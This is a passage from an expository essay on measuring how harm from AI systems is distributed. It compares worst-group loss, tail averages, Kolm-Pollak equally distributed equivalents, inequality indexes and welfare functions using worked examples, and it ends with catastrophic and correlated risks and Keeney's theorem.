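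The first test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The worst distortion among six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learned one mix for everybody. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse under the single mix than it would have with no learning. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36. Both were small tests of choosing from a fixed menu, and neither involved training a language model.

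Distortion is also relative. If every available answer became half as useful to everyone, each group's distortion would stay the same. A developer who tracked only the worst distortion could therefore miss uniform harm, as could one who tracked only the gap between groups.

### How much the worst-off group decides

Worst-group loss responds to uniform harm, but not to the number of people harmed. It is 0.40 for both System A and System C, although A has 20 expected victims and C has 400. Minimising it can even lead to far more victims. If the only alternative to System A exposed everyone to a risk of 0.399, a minimax rule would select that alternative because its worst-group loss is slightly lower, and expected victims would rise from 20 to 399.

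Martinez and colleagues' restriction would not prevent this. Neither system is wasteful, because the alternative is better for S and A is better for M. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) develops another refinement, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group, then that of the second worst-off, and so on. This breaks the tie between A and C in favour of A, but it still ranks the system with 399 expected victims above A.

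Supporters of such rules often cite the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and the case for giving the worst-off absolute priority in a single decision about risk is weaker. The rule in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* also protects individuals from being outweighed by totals across many people, but it would reject the change because it compares what each person would gain or lose, while worst-group loss considers only the resulting outcomes. Here each member of S would gain 0.001 and each member of M would lose 0.399.

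A single group that is hard to serve can also determine the worst-group loss. If no model can get that group's error below 40 percent, worst-group loss will be at least 40 percent however much the other groups improve. Some researchers therefore minimise the largest regret across groups, where a group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could give it. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) object in *Maximin Relative Improvement* that regret is misleading when a model can help some groups much more than others.

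Han and colleagues give the example of predicting the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages. A model can do better than guessing the average income for both white and non-white workers, but the possible improvement is about ten times as large for non-white workers. The model with the smallest maximum regret achieved 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers. For white workers, it did worse than guessing the average, by 74 percent of their possible improvement. Han and colleagues' own method maximises the smallest share of the possible improvement that any group receives, and it achieved 57 percent for both groups.

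Their argument depends on whether errors of the same size are equally bad for both groups. In units where the possible improvement is 1 for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, minimising regret leaves the two groups about 1.7 and 1.8 units short of their best predictions, while equal shares leave them 0.4 and 4.3 units short. Minimising regret looks fairer if an error of a given size is equally bad for everyone, but equal shares make more sense if errors in the two groups are not comparable. Han and colleagues accept that no single criterion is best in every setting. The choice will come up often, because in 26 percent of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and input they examined, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

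Both remedies also lack some of the advantages of worst-group loss. If every possible model, including the simple guess, became worse by the same amount for everybody, worst-group loss would rise, but regret and shares of improvement would not change.

Chance affects worst-group loss too, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. In the earlier example, where a dozen small groups each have a true error rate of 20 percent, the highest measured rate will average about 25 percent. Diana and colleagues show that the reliability of minimax training depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. In their test on internet traffic, the worst-off group had an error rate of 0.22 percent in the training data and 0.29 percent in new data. The difference is small, but a different group was worst off in the new data.

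### The worst-hit share

A tail average does without groups. Rank people by individual risk, starting with the highest, and write $r_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th risk on that list. The tail average for the worst-hit fraction $q$ is

$$\text{tail}_q = \frac{1}{qn}\sum_{i=1}^{qn} r_{(i)}$$

In finance it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). It equals expected loss when $q$ is 1, and one person's risk when the tail contains only that person.

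| System | Worst-group loss | Worst-hit 5% | Worst-hit 10% | Worst-hit 50% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concentrated harm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| B: scattered harm | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C: heavy harm to everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D: rare shared disaster | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The average over the worst-hit tenth differs between A and C, because 50 of the 100 people in that tenth face no risk under A. B and D have the same figures in every column, because every figure is calculated from individual risks.

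Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, use tail averages to choose public policies and explain why these averages are useful to an auditor who lacks group labels. The tail average for a given fraction of the population is the highest average that any group at least that large could have. Under System A, no group of 100 or more people can face an average risk above 0.20, even if no one has identified that group.

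However, nobody can observe individual risks. An auditor sees only who was harmed, and both A and B harm about 20 people. The 100 worst-hit people include about 20 who were harmed and 80 who were not, so the tail average of the outcomes is about 0.20 for both systems. To tell A from B, the auditor must estimate each person's risk from recorded traits, and will again miss anyone with a rare, unrecorded illness. Outcomes that vary by degree, such as lost income, give more information, but the worst-hit people will still include some who were unlucky rather than at high risk.

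The choice of fraction can also decide which system looks better. If another system exposes everyone to a risk of 0.04, System A has the higher tail average for every fraction below one half and the lower tail average for every fraction above it. An analyst who chose the fraction after seeing the results could therefore support either system.

Fan and colleagues say that the worst-off fraction a policy is designed for should depend on the problem and on knowledge of the field. In their example, which uses data from a US job-training experiment, policies designed for the worst-off 25 or 30 percent of people also did fairly well when judged by other fractions, but those designed for the worst-off 80 percent, or for everyone, could leave the bottom quarter substantially worse off.

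Whatever the fraction, a tail average can miss an improvement that many people would find obvious. The Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, holds that moving some harm from a worse-off person to a better-off person makes things better if the total stays the same and the two do not change places. Suppose the operator of System A cuts the risk of each member of S from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises the risk of 50 members of M from 0 to 0.10. There are still 20 expected victims, and the worst-hit people are safer. But the average over the worst-hit tenth is still 0.20, because all 100 affected people are in that tenth and count equally.

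Fan and colleagues show that a tail average changes only when such a transfer crosses the cut-off. The average over the worst-hit 5 percent, for instance, would fall from 0.40 to 0.30. If both people are outside the tail, a transfer has no effect because neither is counted. They also show that a suitable average of the tail averages for every possible fraction avoids the problem. It gives the most weight to the worst-hit person and gradually less to each person further down the list, so every such transfer changes the result.

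## Averages adjusted for inequality

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a way to adjust average income for inequality. Suppose one person earns $20,000 and another earns $80,000. The average is $50,000, but someone who dislikes inequality might think this only as good as both people earning $40,000. That $40,000 is the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the income that would be as good for everyone to have as the actual unequal incomes.

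For harm, the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) is the level that, if everyone bore it, would be as bad as the actual uneven distribution. For people who object to uneven harm, the EDE is higher than the average. Unlike a tail average, which counts only the worst-hit fraction, it counts everyone's harm.

### Deriving the formula

To calculate the EDE, we need a function $f$ that scores how bad a given amount of harm is for one person. If $f$ gets steeper as harm grows, extra harm matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. The EDE is the amount of harm whose score equals the average score:

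$$f(\text{EDE}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(h_i)$$

Many functions get steeper, so we need something more to choose between them. Suppose we require that adding the same amount to everyone's harm never changes which of two distributions is worse. Then the extra weight one person gets over another can depend only on the difference between their harms. Harms of 0.1 and 0 must compare in the same way as harms of 0.6 and 0.5. The slope of $f$ therefore has to grow by the same factor with every equal step in harm, which is what the exponential function $e^{kh}$ does. Putting it into the equation and taking logarithms gives

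$$\text{EDE} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{k h_i}\right)$$

This is the Kolm-Pollak form, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. The number $k$ sets the degree of inequality aversion. When $k$ is close to zero, $e^{kh}$ is almost linear in $h$ and the EDE is close to the plain average. As $k$ grows, the largest harm dominates the sum and the EDE approaches the maximum.

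If everyone's harm rises by $c$, every term in the sum gains a factor of $e^{kc}$, which the logarithm turns back into $c$. The EDE therefore rises by exactly $c$, while a between-group gap would not move. We can also split the EDE into the average $L$ and a term for spread:

$$\text{EDE} = L + \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{k(h_i - L)}\right)$$

The second term depends only on how far each person's harm is from the average. It is zero when everyone bears the same harm and positive otherwise.

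### The four systems again

Using individual risks as the harms and setting $k$ to 5, the EDE for System A is

$$\frac{1}{5}\ln\left(0.05\,e^{5 \times 0.40} + 0.95\,e^{0}\right) \approx 0.055$$

| System | Average | Spread term | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: concentrated harm | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| B: scattered harm | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| C: heavy harm to everyone | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| D: rare shared disaster | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |

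The EDE distinguishes A from B, which have the same expected loss, and B from C, which have the same gap. It does not distinguish B from D, because it is calculated from each person's risk, without information about which people are harmed together. An analyst can also apply the formula to outcomes instead of risks.

When $k$ is 5, a small increase in risk counts $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as much for a member of S as for a member of M. The EDE also falls, from 0.055 to 0.038, when 0.10 of risk is moved from each member of S to a different member of M, a transfer that the average over the worst-hit tenth did not reflect.

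Changing $k$ can reverse a ranking. Suppose the alternative to System A exposes everyone to a risk of 0.05, which means 50 expected victims compared with System A's 20. The alternative's EDE is 0.05 for every $k$.

| Inequality aversion | EDE of System A | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.020 | Uniform risk of 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.030 | Uniform risk of 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.045 | Uniform risk of 0.05 |
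| 5 | 0.055 | System A |
| 10 | 0.130 | System A |
| 20 | 0.251 | System A |

The two systems have the same EDE when $k$ is about 4.5. Above that, the system with 30 more expected victims ranks as better because it spares 50 people a 40 percent risk. A minimax rule is much more extreme, and would rank even a uniform risk of 39.9 percent as better than System A. The EDE would give that ranking only if $k$ were above about 3,000.

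### Why an income formula misjudges harm

Atkinson's inequality index is the share of total income that society could give up without being worse off, if it divided the rest equally. In the example of two earners, it is 20 percent. Researchers later began to put pollution and health risks into the formula in place of income. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, explain that this goes wrong because the formula gives extra weight to people with low values, who are the worst off if the values are incomes but the best off if they are risks.

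At a common setting of 0.5 for inequality aversion, Atkinson's formula averages the square roots of people's incomes and squares the result. For the risks under System A, this gives

$$\left(0.05 \times \sqrt{0.40}\right)^2 = 0.001$$

If we read this figure as an equally distributed equivalent (EDE) for harm, System A is only as bad as a system that exposes everyone to a 1 in 1,000 risk. System A would then look twenty times better than System B, although both have 20 expected victims.

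Sheriff and Maguire repair the formula by reversing the sign of the inequality aversion, so that high values count most. With an inequality aversion of −1, we square the risks, average them and take the square root, which gives 0.089 for System A. This correctly puts A above B. However, the ranking of two systems can still depend on whether we record the risk of harm or the chance of escaping it. Applying Atkinson's original formula to the chances of escape, with an inequality aversion of 1, gives an EDE of 0.975, which corresponds to a risk of 0.025. System A is therefore worse than a uniform risk of 0.05 by the first calculation and better by the second. Sheriff and Maguire prove that no EDE for the chances of escape would agree with the repaired formula in every case.

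The Kolm-Pollak form does not have this problem. For a good thing, such as the chance of escape, it puts a minus sign in front of $k$, and then

$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k(1-h_i)}\right) = 1 - \text{EDE}$$

For System A this gives 0.945, which corresponds to the same risk of 0.055 as before.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) proposes measuring "malfare", or overall harm across groups, because models are usually trained to reduce losses rather than increase benefits. Minimising a classifier's mistakes and maximising its correct answers lead to the same choice if we add up the results across groups or look only at the worst-off group. Cousins shows that for measures between those extremes, minimising malfare is generally not the same as maximising welfare.

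Cousins's measures are power means, the same family as Sheriff and Maguire's repaired formula. When everyone's harm rises by the same amount, they rise by less than that amount. If everyone's risk under System A rose by 0.10, the version that uses squares would rise by only 0.059, because the harm would become less uneven in relative terms. The Kolm-Pollak EDE would rise by the full 0.10. An advantage of power means is that their inequality aversion has no units, whereas $k$ has to change whenever the units of harm do. If an analyst wrote the risks under System A as percentages and forgot to divide $k$ by 100, the EDE would be 39.4 percent, almost the maximum.

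### Cancer risk from pressed wood

Sheriff and Maguire applied the Kolm-Pollak form to a US proposal to limit formaldehyde fumes from pressed wood, which is common in furniture and new houses. At the existing level of fumes, the average risk of fatal cancer was 1.217 per million people and the EDE was 1.352. The proposal would lower the EDE to 1.294, and a stricter rule against adding any formaldehyde would lower it to 1.141.

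The proposal lowered the EDE by 0.073 for people below the poverty line and by 0.055 for those above it, although richer people might have been expected to gain most because they are more likely to have new furniture and new homes. The plain averages would have ranked both the three policies and the five racial and ethnic groups in the same order as the EDE did, so adjusting for inequality changed the size of the figures here but did not change any decision.

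Sheriff and Maguire justify the EDE by imagining a person who will randomly receive the outcome of somebody in the population. If the outcomes are doses of pollution, a cautious person has reason to prefer an even distribution. But if the outcomes are probabilities of harm, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 people has the same 0.02 chance of being harmed under System A as under System B. They should be indifferent if they care only about whether they are harmed. Anyone who applies the EDE to risks therefore needs another reason to care about the spread, such as Diamond's view that people should have a fair chance of escaping harm.

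The EDE helps with comparisons between groups. Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, point out that comparing group averages can make society look better merely because an analyst has divided people into fewer groups. This can't happen if the analyst calculates an EDE for each group and combines them with the same formula, because the result is always the EDE for the whole population. If half of S are men and half are women, both sexes have an EDE of 0.055 under System A, and so does the population. Starting from the average risk for each sex would give only 0.02. The calculation still requires an estimate of each person's risk, as a tail average does.

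### The same formula in model training

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, propose training models to minimise a "tilted" loss instead of the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$, and $N$ is the number of examples. The formula is the Kolm-Pollak EDE with $t$ in place of $k$, although Li and colleagues introduce it through statistics, information theory and optimisation. A positive $t$ makes training concentrate on the examples with the highest loss. Li and colleagues use it to improve results for badly served groups and rare categories, and report that training takes at most two to three times as long as usual.

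Minimax training uses exponential weights too, but in tilted training a fixed $t$ limits how far they can favour the worst-off.

Li and colleagues also use negative values of $t$, which give examples with high losses less weight in training. This is useful when those examples are errors in the data, such as wrong labels. But members of a small group whom the model serves badly can also have high losses, and they would get less weight too. With $t$ set to −5, System A would score 0.009, less than half of System B's score. A positive $t$ gives high losses more weight, which can make a model fit wrong labels. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) examines how well the method's results carry over to new data, including when noise or outliers have distorted the data.

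### Measures of spread alone

Many inequality indexes, like the Theil index, ignore the level of harm. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which here is the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average risk. It is 0.95 for System A and zero for both B and C. If everyone's risk under System A rose by 0.10, the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.16, as if the system had improved. Sheriff and Maguire stress that a less equal distribution is not necessarily worse, because total levels matter too. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, say that such measures can suit a setting where equality itself is the main goal.

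In *Fairboard*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) used seven of these indexes to assess 18 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. They ran the models on scans from 648 patients and included 576 in the main analysis. Differences between patients explained 31 to 72 percent of the variation in performance, depending on the measure and the part of the tumour. Differences between models explained only 4 to 22 percent. A hospital that chose the model with the best average would therefore still find that it worked much better for some patients than for others. Some of this variation may be unavoidable, because some tumours are harder to outline and the experts who supplied the correct outlines don't always agree.

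Because the indexes don't measure the level of performance, Ruffle and colleagues ranked the models separately on performance and equality, then combined the two rankings. They tried five sets of weights, from 90 percent on performance to 90 percent on equality. The same four models, all from 2021 or 2023, took the top four places under every set of weights, and one of them ranked first on both performance and equality.

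Their equality ranking applied the same indexes to overlap scores, where higher is better, and to errors in millimetres, where lower is better. Sheriff and Maguire's argument helps to explain why this is a weakness. Suppose one model places a tumour's edge 2 mm off for one patient and 4 mm off for another, while a second model is 12 mm and 14 mm off. The Gini coefficient is 0.17 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so the second model looks more equal although it is 10 mm worse for both patients. Atkinson's index, as they used it, also gives extra weight to the patients with the smallest errors. These problems may have had little effect on the overall ranking, since most of their performance measures were scores rather than errors.

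### An index built from incident reports

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) adapted the Gini coefficient to decide which kinds of AI harm need attention most urgently. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents involving AI and other automated systems, which recorded the type of harm and who was affected. They ranked nine groups of people by how serious harm to each would be, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. They describe this ranking as illustrative and say users can choose their own.

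The index is defined as the area under a curve. If $f_j$ is the share of a harm's annotations that concern the group with rank $j$, and there are $M$ groups, the area works out to

$$\text{AIH} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{M} j f_j - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The score is the average rank of the affected groups, rescaled. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

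Vei and colleagues deliberately measure how incidents are distributed among groups rather than how many occur. If every group suffered ten times as many incidents, the shares would stay the same and so would the index. The index also gives the same score, 0.5, to a harm that affects all nine groups equally and to one that affects only workers, who are fifth in the ranking.

The index can also register widespread harm through the "general public" group, which is one of the nine. If every annotation for a type of harm named the general public, the index would be 0.94. But this depends on how annotators label incidents and on someone having ranked that group at the top. Under other rankings, the score for political and economic harms could be as low as 0.13. Vei and colleagues found that the order of the harm types barely changed when they randomly swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups.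 This is good evidence that small disagreements about the ranking don't matter much, but large ones could.

### Welfare functions for AI

An EDE is a social welfare function, which scores outcomes by how everyone fares. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that developers already use one when they train a model for accuracy. The usual accuracy measure treats a correct prediction as equally valuable to everyone and gives everyone equal weight. Rosenfeld and Xu want developers to make such choices openly, with weights set by a "social planner", which might be a company's management or a government.

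Their weights can depend on a person's circumstances, such as having a low income, whereas the weights in an EDE depend on how much harm the person suffers. Both approaches need information that people may have reason to distort. Rosenfeld and Xu note that if a system gave more accurate predictions to users who said they had more at stake, users could benefit from exaggerating.

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) use a welfare function to study how many questions a chatbot should ask before it answers. Each question takes the user's time, but a chatbot that asks too few has to guess, and its guesses will tend to suit people with common tastes. In their theoretical model, when few people have unusual tastes, asking nothing can give the best average result even if one question would help those people.

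One test of the idea used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. A simulated system asked questions to work out which kinds each person liked, and each question took away 0.3 times what a correct guess added. The best number of questions was four with no inequality aversion, nine with inequality aversion set to 5, and all ten with it set to 10. Asking all ten questions gave people almost equal results but a lower average.

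In their theoretical model, however, greater inequality aversion did not always lead to more questions. Each question took away as much benefit as a correct guess provided, so someone for whom every guess was wrong got no benefit. After many questions, only a few guesses remain, and they are more likely to all be wrong. At very high inequality aversion, the best policy was again to ask nothing. A developer therefore can't assume that asking more questions is fairer without considering the burden on users.

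### Who chooses the inequality aversion

The EDE is now common in studies of access to shops and services, where analysts choose the inequality aversion. They usually state it as a unitless coefficient and convert it into $k$. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) gives a typical range of 0.5 to 2, and *Electric Vehicles Limit Equitable Access to Essential Services During Blackouts* (2024) uses 1.75. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024) cites a comparison of ten US cities whose ranking changed with the inequality aversion.

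Sheriff and Maguire convert the coefficient by multiplying it by the sum of everyone's harms and dividing by the sum of their squares. For System A this gives

$$k = \text{coefficient} \times \frac{50 \times 0.40}{50 \times 0.40^2} = 2.5 \times \text{coefficient}$$

The typical range therefore corresponds to values of $k$ from 1.25 to 5. A coefficient of 1.75 would make System A slightly better than a uniform risk of 0.05, while a coefficient of 2 would make it slightly worse. An analyst also has to use the same $k$ for every system. Repeating the conversion for System B would multiply the coefficient by 50 instead of 2.5, so the analyst would be judging the two systems by different standards.

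Experiments and surveys give estimates of the inequality-aversion coefficient that differ too much to settle which value to use. Sheriff and Maguire cite experiments on income that put it at around 0.25, while *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) cites surveys with averages of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. If these figures applied to AI harm, the EDE of System A could be anywhere from 0.023 to 0.10.

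People's answers may also depend on how the question is put. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that with a coefficient of 2, taking almost $4 from one person to give $1 to someone half as rich counts as an improvement, which sounds extreme. Yet 2 sounds fairly moderate when described as the lowest coefficient at which a transfer always counts as an improvement if the richer person loses the same percentage of income as the poorer person gains and they don't change places.

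Fleurbaey and Zambrano suggest asking how much we could justify taking from one of two people with the same income to make the other enormously rich. In the Kolm-Pollak form, the limit is $\ln 2/k$, if the person has that much to lose. The same reasoning gives $k$ a concrete meaning for harm. Suppose two people each face a 40 percent risk, and we can remove one person's risk completely by raising the other's. With $k$ at 5, the second person's risk could rise to about 52 percent. If we counted only expected victims, it could rise to 80 percent.

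The protection is much weaker when many people benefit. Under System B, where all 1,000 people face a risk of 0.02, the same formula would allow one person's risk to rise to about 0.93 if this made the other 999 completely safe. The expected number of victims would fall from 20 to about one. Someone who compares burdens person by person, as in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, might still reject the change, because no one else's risk would fall by more than 0.02.

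A company that chooses $k$ after seeing its results could favour its own product, much as it could by choosing a convenient fraction for a tail average. Sheriff and Maguire report their results for several values of $k$, and in the formaldehyde case the conclusions held for all of them. But when System A is compared with a uniform risk of 0.05, any range of $k$ that includes 4.5 gives conflicting answers. Someone then has to decide how many extra victims are acceptable in exchange for a more even distribution. Chen and Hooker similarly complain that the parameter in a related family of welfare functions is hard to interpret between its two extremes, which are maximising the total and helping only the worst-off.

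### One scale, one number

An EDE also requires a common scale for different people's harms. This is simple when everyone faces the same kind of harm, as in the running example, but much harder when a system causes lost income, distress and physical injury. Vei and colleagues avoid the problem by using only rankings. They argue that annotators may agree that an injury is worse than a financial loss without agreeing on how much worse. But rankings alone aren't enough to calculate an average or an EDE.

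An analyst could calculate a separate EDE for each kind of harm, but this would miss people who suffer moderately from several kinds at once. It would also leave out people's other circumstances. Sheriff and Maguire acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which compares people's exposure to pollution while holding income constant. A poor person and a rich person with the same cancer risk count equally, even if the poor person is much less able to cope with illness. Sheriff and Maguire mention a more complete measure, the income in perfect health that a person would accept in place of their actual income and health, but they call its data requirements "daunting".

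Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that critics object to welfare functions because they are subjective and require comparing benefits between people. They answer the first objection by noting that a plain average also involves a choice. In the EDE formula, this is the choice to set $k$ close to zero, and anyone who uses a larger $k$ must at least state it.

That is a good reply to people who think the average is neutral, but an EDE can still mislead. Its units make it look like a measured risk, although nobody under System A faces a risk of 0.055 and the average is 0.02. A reader who sees only the EDE can't tell whether everyone faces a risk of 0.055 or 50 people face a risk of 0.4. A reader who thinks $k$ should be 1 also can't correct the figure without the individual risks.

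## Global catastrophe and risks that strike everyone at once

Human extinction would leave no gap in deaths between groups, however finely an auditor divided people. Measures that don't compare groups do reflect the risk of extinction, but they don't distinguish it from a hazard that strikes people independently. If extinction has a probability of 1 in 1,000, everyone's individual risk is 0.001, and so are the expected loss, the worst-group loss, the tail average for any fraction and the EDE of people's risks. These values would be the same for a hazard that killed each person independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but that hazard would kill about 8 million people and leave more than 8 billion alive.

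### Does catastrophe fall on everyone equally?

Even if everyone died, some people would lose more than others. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) measures the loss from a death by comparing the life a person would have had with a life that ends at their current age. If everyone would otherwise live to 80, a 10-year-old would lose 70 years to extinction and a 75-year-old would lose five. An auditor who recorded years lost instead of deaths would find a 65-year gap between them. This gap wouldn't show how bad extinction is. If everyone alive were 10 years old, extinction would destroy more years of life, but the gap would be zero.

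Many of the catastrophes that AI researchers worry about would leave most people alive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, defines an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. A million deaths would be a global death rate of only about 0.012 percent, or one person in 8,000. If all the victims lived in one country of 10 million people, a tenth of its people would die, and its death rate would be 10 percentage points higher than the rest of the world's. The definition also covers a loss of just over $100 billion spread evenly over the world's population, or about $12 each.

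Who suffers most depends on the kind of disaster. An engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people in places with few hospitals, while a cyberattack that stopped electronic payments might do the most damage in rich countries that rely on them. A measure of the gap between groups can reflect such catastrophes only to the extent that their harm is uneven.

The people who gain from running a risk may not be the ones who bear it. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as a form of moral hazard, which usually means that people take less care when others will bear the consequences. However, they asked the experts who is responsible for dealing with the risks and did not ask who profits from them.

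*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) explains one reason a company's owners can have too little incentive to prevent a very large accident. The company may not have enough money to pay for the damage, and limited liability protects the owners' other assets. If a company worth $10 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its owners can lose only the $10 billion. A government can require such a company to buy insurance, but an extreme disaster might also destroy the insurers and the courts.

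A table that records only harm can't show who gains. Suppose System D brings its 50 owners a benefit that each of them values as much as avoiding a 5 percent risk of harm. After subtracting the 2 percent risk of disaster that everyone faces, the owners are better off by 0.03 and everyone else is worse off by 0.02. The gap in the overall result is therefore 0.05, even though the gap in harm is zero.

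### The dispute over whose harm counts

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a dispute that became public after a letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Some people in AI ethics accuse safety researchers of elitism. They say these researchers care about harm only if it reaches the majority, whereas harm from algorithms is likely to fall mainly on minorities. The linguist Emily Bender suggested that elites focus on extinction because few other AI harms are likely to affect them. Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the possibility of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. The article calls both portrayals stereotypes and says that many people fit neither.

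A safety researcher can answer the charge of elitism by saying that a threat to everyone is also a threat to marginalised people. This is true in the running example, where System D exposes each member of the small group S to the same 0.02 risk as everyone else. But System A exposes them to a risk of 0.40. If only one system could be made safe, a member of S would do better to choose to make A safe unless the probability of D's disaster were above 0.40. A member of the larger group M would always choose D, because A never harms anyone in M. Preventing a global disaster would therefore help marginalised people, but it does not follow that they should want it to come first.

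They would have a stronger interest in preventing disaster if it were likely to hit them hardest, as some disasters short of extinction might. The charge of elitism also doesn't fit someone who simply adds up victims, since Systems A and D have the same expected number.

According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, the main disagreement is probably about how likely AI is to escape human control. A better measure of harm would not settle that, because two people can agree completely about how to measure harm and still set different priorities. Someone who thinks D's disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000 expects it to harm 0.1 people on average and will put A first, while someone who thinks the probability is 1 in 10 expects 100 victims and will put D first.

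The two sides also disagree about attention. *AI and the falling sky* (2024) argues that headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate problems, including how to share the risks and benefits of AI fairly with historically disadvantaged groups. It nevertheless recommends taking existential risk seriously alongside those problems. The division between catastrophic and social harms is not a clean one in any case. The experts in the 2026 study put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for five kinds of risk, even with practical safeguards in place. One of the five was inequality and unemployment. (The figures are averages of experts' opinions, and the wide definition of catastrophe makes them hard to compare with estimates of extinction.)

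### The same risks, separately or together

Every person faces a risk of 0.02 under both System B and System D, and each has 20 expected victims. The risks are independent under B, so the number of victims is usually within four or five of 20, whereas under D it is either zero or 1,000.

The variance of the number harmed picks up this difference. It is the average squared distance between the number harmed and the expected number. For independent risks it is

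$$\sum_i r_i(1-r_i)$$

which gives 50 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 12 for System A and 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6 for System B. For System D the calculation is

$$0.98 \times (0-20)^2 + 0.02 \times (1000-20)^2 = 19{,}600$$

Even a weak link between people's risks has a large effect when there are many people. If every pair of people under System B had a correlation of $\rho$, the variance would be

$$19.6 \times (1 + 999\rho)$$

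A correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to about 215, and a perfect correlation would turn B into D. The smaller correlation would be hard to notice by following any two people, because a person whose neighbour had been harmed would still have only about a 3 percent risk.

Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, show why so many measures fail to distinguish B from D. They examined standard cost-benefit analysis, a utilitarian sum, and two kinds of prioritarian sum, which give extra weight to the worse-off. All four score each person only on that person's own wealth and risk, then add up the scores. The total is therefore the same whether someone dies alone or with a thousand others. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the leading economic models of climate change also add up utilities, so their results don't depend on whether deaths come together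 either.

Past records may not show the link either. If System D carried its 2 percent risk each year, it would have an 82 percent chance of harming nobody for ten years. System B would harm about 200 people in that time. An auditor who relied on reported incidents would probably conclude that D was the safer system.

### Keeney's theorem

Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that, when risks are independent, making people's risks more equal makes disasters more likely.

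The argument is easiest to follow with two people. Their risks of death are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the first is larger. Because the risks are independent, the probability that both die is $p_1p_2$. Now move a small amount of risk, $\delta$, from the first person to the second, without making the second person's risk the larger one. The probability that both die becomes

$$(p_1-\delta)(p_2+\delta) = p_1p_2 + \delta(p_1-p_2-\delta)$$

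The last term is positive, so two deaths are now more likely. The expected number of deaths hasn't changed, so the probability of no deaths has risen by the same amount and the probability of exactly one death has fallen.

Other people whose risks are independent of these two people's risks don't affect the argument, so an analyst can repeat the transfer until everyone has the same risk. Each transfer makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. Here, one distribution is more catastrophic than another with the same expected number of deaths if it ranks as worse whenever each additional death counts for more than the one before.

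Replacing System A with System B is such a series of transfers. It equalises the risks and raises the variance from 12 to 19.6. For independent risks, the variance is

$$\sum_i r_i - \sum_i r_i^2$$

The first sum is the expected number of victims, which stays at 20, and the second is smallest when everyone's risk is the same.

Keeney's theorem shows that risk equity and catastrophe aversion conflict, but the conflict is minor here. System B has less than a one in a million chance of harming more than 50 people, so few would call it catastrophic in the ordinary sense. With independent risks and 20 expected victims, the variance in the number of victims cannot exceed 20, however the risks are shared. D's variance of 19,600 comes almost entirely from the correlation between people's risks, whereas Keeney's theorem assumes that the risks are independent.

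### Equal risks when people's fates are linked

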